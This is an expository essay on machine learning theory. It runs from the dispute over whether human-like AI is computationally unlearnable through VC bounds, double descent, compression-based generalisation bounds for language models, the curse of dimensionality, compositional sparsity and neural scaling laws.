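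van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer an actual theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. The engineer can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, any learning method is allowed, and some program that behaves like a person is sure to exist. The task is to find a program of at most $K$ bits that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. Even this only has to succeed with a small probability, as long as neither margin shrinks too fast when situations get more complex.

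The proof that no fast method can do this works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a single bit. The problem is to tell whether some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin flip, given a guarantee that one of these is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

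Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts never did, one almost certainly doesn't. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys", and they extend this conclusion to separate abilities such as language and perception.

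Unlike in the no-free-lunch theorem, the data here contain the answer. If a perfect program of at most a million bits exists, about 140 million examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that any program within that limit that fits them all is right at least 90% of the time. But the engineer has no fast way to find a program that fits among the roughly $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. Of the four parts of a predictor's error, this is the error from limited computation.

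Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the argument. $\mathcal{D}$ is meant to be the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, because the learning method has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its general type are hard in the worst case.

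The same reasoning would also rule out tasks that machines have already learned. The mathematics does not refer to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no machine can learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks have done so since 2012. The reasoning would even imply that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

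Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured. A record of chess moves obeys the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities at every scale. The known examples of unlearnable distributions, such as the output of a cryptographic function built to look random, are different. A learner whose inductive bias suits the structure might succeed where a blind search would fail, as networks designed for images do with photographs. People can carry out almost any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, so their behaviour could include such hard cases. But they carry out these algorithms with pen and paper, and a record that includes the intermediate steps may be much easier to learn from.

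Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because, they argue, Dr. Ingenia has it easier than any real engineer. Dr. Ingenia does have it easier on the data and the standard for success, but must also find a method that works on every distribution. No real engineer needs such a method, and requiring one makes the imagined task harder. Existing systems also appear to meet the theorem's standard. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, even in nontrivial situations such as passages thousands of words long. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof leaves open whether human-like AI is learnable.

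The theorem also depends on the unproved assumption that no fast method solves every problem in NP, because NP-hardness implies intractability only if that is true. The method in the proof uses random sampling, so the assumption must also rule out fast randomised methods. This makes it at least as strong as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

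In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once, grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$ in the worst case. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), which gives an algorithm that takes time $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

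The proof by van Rooij and colleagues doesn't use this hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect the proof. The refutation does weaken the presumption that an NP-hard problem needs exponential time, though the practical difference may be small. A running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, for example, would still require about $10^{30}$ steps for $n$ = 10,000. P versus NP remains open, but even a proof that P ≠ NP would not answer Guerzhoy's objection, because the hard distributions might still have nothing to do with how people behave.

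## Networks with more parameters than data

The guarantee for a finite class of rules depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can vary continuously, giving infinitely many rules. Learning theory also has a guarantee for infinite classes, but it is too loose to limit the error of a network with many more parameters than training examples. Such networks often do well on new cases, though statisticians long expected them to do badly.

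### VC dimension and the classical guarantee

Even an infinite class of yes-or-no rules can label $n$ examples in only finitely many ways. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built a theory on this fact. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label the set in every possible way. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane can divide three points in all eight ways if the points aren't in a row, but they can't divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

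A class with $d = 3$ can label 100 examples in at most 166,751 ways, out of about $10^{30}$ conceivable ones. The logarithm of this smaller number takes the place of the logarithm of the number of rules. A refined version of the argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule $h$ in the class satisfies

$$|R(h) - \hat R(h)| \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the error on the training examples, $R(h)$ is the error on new cases and $c$ is a fixed constant. Theorists call this uniform convergence, because the two errors are close for all the rules at once, including whichever one the learner picks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, review the central theorem, which is that a class has this property for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. They also warn against equating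 VC dimension with the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, though, VC dimension does grow with the number of parameters.

Without the constant and the δ term, the bound on the gap between training and test error is √(d/n). For straight lines and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.017. For a class of networks with d = 1,000,000 and n = 50,000 examples, it is √20, or about 4.5. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, this bound doesn't rule out any test error.

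A learner without a guarantee of success won't necessarily fail. Predicting failure requires a lower bound on error, and the reasoning behind the worst-case version of the no-free-lunch theorem provides one. If inputs are drawn uniformly from a million that the class shatters, then for any learner that sees 50,000 examples, some labelling gives an expected error rate of at least about 48%. But this holds only for the worst distribution, where the label of one input carries no information about any other. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a very flexible class may still work well on distributions that suit it.

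Textbooks often left out this distinction. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

### Networks that fit random labels

The theory could be reconciled with successful networks if ordinary training reached only a small part of the class, making the effective VC dimension low. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so that there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. They then trained several networks on these labels with the same settings as on the true ones.

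| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

All four networks had zero training error with the true labels. They fitted random labels almost as well, but did no better than guessing on the test set. If training could reach only a small class of rules, the training error with random labels would have been high.

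The small Inception network had a gap between training and test error of about 14 percentage points when trained on the true labels and 90 when trained on random ones. Any measure that depends only on the class of rules, as VC dimension does, is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the network did well on the true labels.

The networks in the table ran without regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely. Regularisation helped but wasn't essential. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network classified 59.8% of test images correctly without regularisation and 77.8% with it. Even with two of the three regularisation techniques switched on, the network could fit 91% of random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only $2n + p$ parameters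 to fit any labels on $n$ examples of $p$ numbers each. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, this comes to about 102,000 parameters, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

In the paper's results, an Inception network with no training errors classified 89% of the test images correctly. O'Reilly's *The machine learning paradox* wrongly cites the paper for a "fundamental limit" by which a system that is 100% accurate on its training set "will always do poorly on the test set".

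### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and co-authors described how test error changes as a class of rules grows. The error first falls and then rises, as in the textbook account, and peaks when the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. It then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Belkin's group found this pattern, called double descent, in neural networks, decision trees and combinations of several models. Wilson traces it back to at least 1989.

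Linear regression has the same pattern and is simple enough to calculate. Suppose there are 100 examples whose outcomes contain noise of variance σ², and the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution. With 50 inputs per example, this noise adds about 1.02σ² to the expected squared error on a new case. With 98 inputs it adds 98σ², because a fit with almost as many coefficients as examples needs very large coefficients to match the noise.

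With more than 100 inputs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the set whose squares have the smallest sum. The error from noise then falls to about 1.01σ² with 200 inputs and 0.11σ² with 1,000. This choice also shrinks the estimates of real effects, so a larger model has a lower total error only if the error from noise falls by more than the error from shrinkage rises.

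Zhang and colleagues showed that in linear models gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters if it starts from zero. This is an implicit inductive bias, a preference among equally good fits that the designers did not specify. In neural networks, the bias seems to be toward rules with short descriptions, as Goldblum and colleagues found.

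Wilson argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. His examples include a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that is heavier for higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve, yet it can also match pure noise exactly. Wilson also doubts that gradient descent is the main reason networks tend toward simple fits. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit the training data, and the resulting networks were competitive on new cases. This suggests that most parameter settings that fit the training data also work well on new cases, and that a training method would be likely to find a bad setting only if it were biased toward bad ones.

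A small sum of squares is at best a rough sign that a solution is good. Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing images of handwritten digits raised the square root of that sum from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

### Guarantees for large networks

The √(d/n) guarantee charges a learner for every rule it might have chosen. Another kind of guarantee, almost as old, charges only for the rule it did choose. Before seeing the data, one gives each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

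$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

With equal weights on a finite class, the bound reduces to the textbook formula, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes. Weights that halve with each extra bit of description give the bound in terms of description length that Goldblum and colleagues used. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, extend the idea to a learner that picks its rule at random from a distribution $Q$, with a penalty that depends on how far $Q$ is from $P$. The weights work like a prior, but they don't have to reflect anyone's beliefs, and the bound still holds if they are badly chosen, although it will be loose.

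Unlike bounds based on VC dimension, these bounds can distinguish a network trained on random labels from one trained on true labels. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten categories must contain at least about 166,000 bits of information. The formula then gives an error bound above 1, which correctly guarantees nothing. A network trained on the true labels can be compressed much further. Wilson reports a 2022 result that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

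Language models were harder to cover because they predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and tokens in the same document aren't independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative guarantees by treating each document as one example. But a language model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that document-level bounds require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruins its performance.

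*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) therefore counted tokens instead. The quantity to bound became the average loss on the next token, given the text before it, and this doesn't require the tokens to be independent. Finzi and colleagues tightened the result. For a model with $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $b$ bits per stored parameter, their bound is roughly

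$$R \le \hat R + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + q, \qquad C \approx \frac{N}{D}\, b \ln 2.$$

Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and $q$ is the loss added by storing the parameters coarsely.

In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, $V$ is 50,000, each parameter takes 3 bits, and the model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The terms after the training loss then add up to about 1.8. With a training loss of about 2, the expected loss is at most about 3.8, compared with 10.8 for blind guessing. A loss of 3.8 is equivalent to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss and all 50,000 for blind guessing. They also computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models, and found that both the bound and the actual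 loss improved with model size. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it failed to compress properly.

Describing a model in fewer bits would tighten the bound. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to do this without storing the parameters. A "student" model generates candidate texts, a "teacher" model trained on real data selects among them, and the student trains on the selected texts. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and the list of selections can rebuild the student exactly. A selection takes few bits to record when the two models nearly agree, so the total number of bits depends on what the student had to learn, not on how many parameters it has.

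With this method, larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. Its guarantees for models with a billion parameters were the best so far, and they tightened as models and data grew together. Memorisation weakens the bound. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse. The guarantee covers only the student, which imitates the original model but isn't identical to it.

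Other researchers have extended the approach to later stages of training and use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models trained on problems whose answers a program can check, where only the change from the earlier model has to be compressed. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade examples.

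These are all upper bounds on error, so they don't limit how well a model can perform. They are also limited in scope. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a low loss on the next token doesn't by itself guarantee the quality of a whole text that the model writes.

### Disagreements over whether a theory exists

Wilson concludes from these results that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because the relevant bounds had existed for decades while the field focused on VC dimension and similar measures.

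Sterkenburg and colleagues think this leaves something unexplained. VC theory links the simplicity of a class of rules to a small gap between training and test error, whatever distribution the data come from. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of individual rules, which depends on the language used to describe them. A compression bound is tight only if some rule that is short in the chosen language fits the data, and whether one does depends on the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that the explanation may lie partly in how people collect and organise data, or in assumptions specific to each field.

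The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Wilson is right that old mathematics covers these networks, because once training has produced a short rule that fits the data, the guarantee holds without any assumption that the world is simple. But that mathematics doesn't explain why short rules fit photographs and text so well, which is what Sterkenburg and colleagues want to know.

Compression bounds also don't fully explain how a network can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well. Suppose that 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random and a network fits all of them. Recording which labels are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the bound on the error rate can't go below about 40%, however many examples there are. The network's actual error rate on new examples with the same label noise could be close to 10%. Explaining such a case takes a more specific analysis,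 like the one for linear regression.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect progress from a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics, which would accurately predict the average behaviour of training instead of proving guarantees for the worst case. As evidence, they cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, the simple behaviour of very wide or deep networks, and regularities such as scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and data. They concede that present understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise describes the field as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions and gaps.

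Kim and Kang (2026) argue in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* that a guarantee based on the i.i.d. assumption is circular when the aim is to learn a true probability, because the assumption presupposes the structure that the learner is supposed to discover. They add that no finite dataset can establish the assumption. The guarantees are indeed conditional, but they are still useful where there are other reasons to believe the assumption. These authors disagree about why large networks work, but none of them derives a limit on what such networks can learn.

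### Using the same test set many times

In practice, researchers also break a second assumption, that a rule is chosen without looking at the test set used to estimate its error on new cases. The estimate is unbiased only if that assumption holds. On public benchmarks, people have tried thousands of models on the same test images, kept the ones that scored well and built on them.

When models are fixed in advance, the damage is small. By the formula for finite classes, testing 1,000 models on 10,000 images leaves a margin of error of only about 0.023. The damage can be much greater when models depend on earlier scores. On a test with 10,000 yes-or-no labels, a contestant could submit 1,000 sets of random answers, reverse each set that scores below 50%, and then take a majority vote. The vote would be right on about 60% of the test set, although the contestant had never looked at an image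 and would score 50% on new ones. The formula now has to cover all $2^{1000}$ votes that could have resulted, which raises the margin to about 0.19.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, a co-author of the random-label paper, and three colleagues checked whether this had happened. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

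The models ranked in almost the same order on the new test sets as on the old ones, and each point of improvement on an old test set went with more than a point on the new one. Overfitting to the old test sets should have made the apparent progress of recent years shrink or vanish on the new ones. Recht's group concluded that reusing the old test sets had done little harm and that the new images were slightly harder. Their ImageNet results depended heavily on how they chose the images. When they kept only those that nearly all crowd workers had matched to the label, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test set.

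In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and co-authors traced most of the ImageNet drop to this selection step. Recht's group had tried to match the new images to the old by the share of workers who agreed with each label. With only a few workers per image, some images had high shares by luck, so the new images were harder to recognise than their shares suggested. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. The i.i.d. assumption rules out such a difference between the two sets of images.

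## Learning from inputs with many dimensions

The guarantees for large networks are upper bounds on error. Statisticians have also proved a lower bound on worst-case error, which rises rapidly with the number of input dimensions. The amount of data needed to learn a smooth relation can grow exponentially with that number, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If classifying photographs were as hard as the theorem allows, 50,000 examples would be nearly useless. Networks learn the task from that many, so classifying photographs must be much easier than the worst case.

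### The cost of each extra input

Suppose a learner has to estimate a function $f$ from $n$ examples. Each example has $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, together written $x$, and an outcome equal to $f(x)$ plus random noise. The learner's risk is the average squared difference between its estimate and $f$. The only assumption about $f$ is that it has a certain smoothness β. With β = 1, $f$ changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. Higher values of β also limit how fast the slopes can change.

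A simple method is to divide the space of inputs into cubes of side $h$ and predict the average outcome in each cube. Within a cube $f$ varies by about $h^\beta$, which contributes about $h^{2\beta}$ to the squared error. (For β above 1, the learner has to fit a polynomial in each cube instead of an average.) Each cube contains about $nh^d$ examples, so noise contributes about $1/(nh^d)$. Smaller cubes lower the first error and raise the second. The two are equal when $h = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, and the risk is then about

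$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

No method can improve on this worst-case risk by more than a constant factor. This can be shown with an $f$ that has a small bump of height $h^\beta$ in every cube, where a separate coin flip decides whether each bump points up or down. The examples in one cube carry no information about the bump in another, and each cube has too few examples to determine its bump's direction reliably. Every method therefore gets some fixed share of the bumps wrong, and each mistake causes a loss of about $h^{2\beta}$. As with the bent coin, the average risk under this prior is a lower bound on the worst-case risk. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) credits the result to Stone (1982).

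Halving the error takes $2^{(2\beta+d)/(2\beta)}$ times as much data.

| Inputs | Smoothness β | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 times as much |
| 4 | 1 | 8 times |
| 100 | 1 | 2⁵¹ times, or about 2 million billion |
| 100 | 2 | 2²⁶ times, or about 67 million |
| 100 | 50 | 4 times |

Extreme smoothness can make up for many inputs, but there is rarely any reason to assume it. If the number of inputs grows in proportion to the logarithm of $n$, the rate doesn't approach zero. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so a million examples are already few for 14 inputs. According to *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023), neural networks can match Stone's rate, but without further assumptions they are subject to the same curse of dimensionality as other methods.

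### Breiman's blessing

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) nevertheless thought that "dimensionality can be a blessing" and advised adding many functions of the inputs instead of removing inputs. One of his examples was the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from both. With 30 inputs, adding all their products up to the fourth degree gives about 40,000 features. This kind of expansion led to a test error of 1.1% on handwritten digits. In another example, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, predicted whether 155 hepatitis patients would survive, using 19 measurements of each. It misclassified 12.3% of the patients, compared with 17.4% for a standard statistical model and 20.6% for predicting that everyone survives.

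Dominitz and Manski reply that the curse is a mathematical property that "should never have been in question", and that some people in machine learning wrongly believe they have broken it.

Breiman's results don't conflict with the theorem. Adding products of the inputs enlarges the class of rules but also increases the error from finite data. The theorem shows how large that error can get for the least favourable smooth function, and in Breiman's examples it was evidently small. Breiman also gave an upper bound on the expected error of a support vector machine, which is the expected number of examples that fix the position of the boundary, divided by the number of examples less one. With 10,000 examples, the bound is about 5% if 500 of them are expected to fix the boundary. If 8,000 are, the bound rises to about 80% and is too weak to be useful.

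Breiman was also wrong to write, as quoted by Dominitz and Manski, that the theory's only assumption is that the data are i.i.d. Under that assumption alone, halving an error can take 2⁵¹ times as much data. Anyone who expects accurate predictions from 100 input variables is also assuming something about the relation to be learned or about where the data lie.

### Data that fill little of the space

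Photographs of a chair on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but a single number, the angle, determines the whole picture, so the photographs lie along a curve in a space of a million dimensions. In the argument with cubes, only the cubes that contain data matter. If covering the data takes about $h^{-p}$ cubes of side $h$, then $p$ is the data's Minkowski dimension, and it replaces $d$ in the rate. For 100 input variables whose values always lie on a four-dimensional surface, halving the error takes 8 times as much data instead of 2⁵¹ times as much.

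*Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) proves that networks can approximate smooth functions on such sets as efficiently as any method can. Real measurements contain noise, which spreads the data off the surface in every direction. *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression* shows that the effective dimension can still be low. If the inputs are normally distributed and their variance falls exponentially from one direction to the next, the effective dimension grows no faster than the square root of log $n$, even though the data fill the whole space.

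### Functions made of small parts

The relation itself may also be simpler than its number of inputs suggests. A house's price might depend on 100 facts through a few intermediate scores, such as location and condition, each of which depends on only a few of the facts. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, worked out how much this helps. He assumed that $f$ is a chain of stages, $f = g_q \circ \dots \circ g_0$, in which every function at stage $i$ has smoothness $\beta_i$ and depends on at most $t_i$ variables. The best achievable risk is then, up to logarithmic factors,

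$$\max_i\; n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)}, \qquad \beta_i^* = \beta_i \prod_{\ell>i} \min(\beta_\ell, 1).$$

The number of inputs $d$ no longer appears in the exponent, and the hardest stage determines the rate. If the stages combine 100 inputs two at a time and each has smoothness 1, halving the error takes 4 times as much data. The rate uses $\beta_i^*$ instead of $\beta_i$ because rough later stages magnify small errors made earlier. If a later stage has smoothness ½, like a square root near zero, halving the error takes 8 times as much data.

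Schmidt-Hieber proved that networks can reach this rate and that no method can beat it in the worst case, provided that later stages don't depend on more variables than earlier ones supply. The curse of dimensionality therefore still applies within each part. If one part depends on 100 variables and has no simpler structure, the factor of 2⁵¹ applies again.

Some older methods can't benefit from the structure at all. Wavelet methods, for example, build a function out of standard local ripples. Schmidt-Hieber proved that for a function of the sum of 100 inputs, with smoothness 1, they need at least about 2⁵¹ times as much data to halve the error, while a network needs about 2.8 times as much. The right inductive bias can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

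The theorem requires that most of the network's parameters be zero and that training come close to the lowest training error possible for such a network. Schmidt-Hieber did not show that gradient descent gets this close. In *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, Kohler and Langer (2019) obtained similar rates without requiring parameters to be zero.

The exponent also leaves out a constant factor, which matters when $d$ is large. In the original proof, this constant could grow like $d^d$, which is $10^{200}$ for 100 inputs. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to published comments, Schmidt-Hieber (2020) reduced this to growth proportional to $d$ for sums of one-input functions. *Rejoinder* also gives another reason why image recognition needs less data than the rates imply. The rates apply to noisy outcomes, but most labels on photographs are correct. When the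 classes are also well separated, the learner has little noise to average out and mainly has to fill the gaps between examples.

Ohad Shamir, one of the commentators, wrote that "we have replaced a 'curse of dimensionality' effect with a 'curse of sparsity'". Dominitz and Manski quote this as evidence that deep learning rests on a strong assumption that few of its users acknowledge. The strength of the assumption depends on how many real-world relations have this sparse structure.

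### Computable functions and learnable ones

In one sense, nearly all useful relations are compositionally sparse. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, use this term for a function made up of parts that each depend on only a few variables, where the number of parts grows no faster than some power of the number of inputs. They argue that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is of this kind, because a computer works through logic gates with a few inputs each, and the number of gates an efficient program uses is limited in the same way.

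A network needs on the order of $10^{100}$ parameters to approximate an arbitrary function of 100 inputs to within 0.1 when only the function's first derivatives are bounded. If the function combines its inputs in pairs, it has 99 parts, and a network with the same layout needs about 100 parameters for each part, or 9,900 in all, ignoring constant factors.

But a small network that computes the right function may be impossible to find. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, agree that efficient computation implies compositional sparsity. But they also cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and co-authors, which implies that no fast method can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs if one-way functions exist, as most cryptography assumes. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem doesn't guarantee good rates for such circuits either, because its constants depend on the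 number of stages, and a circuit can have a great many.

Danhofer and colleagues point out that the problem becomes much easier if the data include intermediate results. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether a string of 100 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so similar strings are no guide. But if the data include the running answer after each digit, each step follows the same rule, which has only four cases because the previous answer and the next digit each have two possible values. Text often contains such steps, as in worked solutions and proofs, and language models can write out their own.

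Engineers build sparsity into image networks by connecting each unit to a small patch of the picture. Poggio and Fraser conjecture that transformers, the networks behind language models, learn sparsity, because their attention mechanism picks out a few relevant earlier words for each prediction. Whether training can find the right structure in general is an open question. The "curse of sparsity" is therefore mainly the difficulty of finding a sparse description with the data and computing power available, rather than whether one exists.

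### Scaling laws

These theorems assume a smoothness and a dimension that nobody knows for text. Researchers can instead train many language models and measure how the loss falls. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

$L$ is the average loss on the next token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Here β is a fitted exponent, not a smoothness. The terms resemble the parts of a predictor's error. $A/N^\alpha$ shrinks as the class of rules grows, $B/D^\beta$ shrinks with more data, and $E$ is the remaining loss. The fitted values were $E$ = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

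These exponents are far better than the worst case for raw text. A model that reads 2,048 tokens has at least 2,048 inputs, and with smoothness 1 the minimax exponent would be about 0.001. The measured data exponent of 0.28 would match an effective dimension of about 5 with smoothness 1 or about 10 with smoothness 2, so the exponent alone doesn't determine the dimension.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed a more specific link in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. If a network with $N$ parameters divides a $d$-dimensional surface into about $N$ regions and fits a flat piece to each, the regions have a width of about $N^{-1/d}$. The error of each flat piece is about the square of that width, and squaring the error gives a loss of about $N^{-4/d}$. This makes α = 4/$d$, so α = 0.34 implies a dimension of about 12.

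An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), reported an exponent of only 0.076 for parameters, which would mean a very different dimension, about 53. Its fitted curves had no constant term $E$. With unlimited data, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a loss of 2.46 at 100 million parameters and 2.04 at a billion. A power law through these two points that falls towards zero instead of 1.69 has an exponent of 0.08. The two groups also counted parameters differently, but much of the apparent disagreement about the exponent may come from whether they included $E$.

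*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an alternative theory that doesn't use dimension. It treats knowledge as a list of separate pieces, where the $k$-th most common is needed with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A model with room for $N$ pieces learns the most common ones, and the pieces it doesn't learn leave a loss proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. With limited data, the model learns only the pieces that occur often enough, and the exponent for data is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.34$ this predicts 0.25, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured.

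That match may be an accident, because a later fit gave a different exponent. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and refitted the same formula. They got a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28, and showed that the original values fit the points poorly.

Theorists have not settled which account is right. Zhao warns that a scaling law can summarise results without identifying their cause, and Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws among the open problems of 2026. The evidence shows that language is much easier to learn than an arbitrary smooth function of thousands of inputs, but researchers have not yet established that a low dimension is the reason.

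### Whether the constant is the randomness of text

The fitted value of $E$ may not equal the irreducible error of text. The second fit moved $E$ from 1.69 to 1.82, yet the two formulas predict almost the same loss for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, about 1.94 and 1.97. When the observed losses are all well above both values of $E$, it is hard to distinguish a fast decline toward the higher value from a slower decline toward the lower one.

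No model in the fit had reached the irreducible error, so the estimate of that error is an extrapolation. Any measured loss is an upper limit on the irreducible error for the same text and inputs, since a perfect predictor would do at least as well. But a finite set of losses can't provide a lower limit unless we assume the formula holds for models of every size.

$E$ also depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. A collection with more computer code or repeated passages is easier to predict, and each token carries more uncertainty when tokens are longer. A value of 1.69 per token equals about 2.4 bits, or about 0.6 bits per character if a token averages four characters. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English passages and estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The agreement is encouraging, although a collection of web pages, books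 and code differs from Shannon's passages.

The irreducible error also depends on the inputs. The DeepMind models processed about 2,000 tokens at a time, and the error can be lower for a model that is given a whole book or can retrieve the author's other writings. The fitted $E$ would also include any error from a weakness in the model family that neither more parameters nor more data would fix. It is therefore safest to treat $E$ as the estimated limit for one family of models, trained in one way on one collection of text.

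### What a floor on loss means for ability

If $E$ were exactly the irreducible error, it would limit how well any system with those inputs could guess the next token, but much of that uncertainty has little to do with ability. For example, a reader who can't guess whether a writer will choose "large" or "big" has not misunderstood anything.

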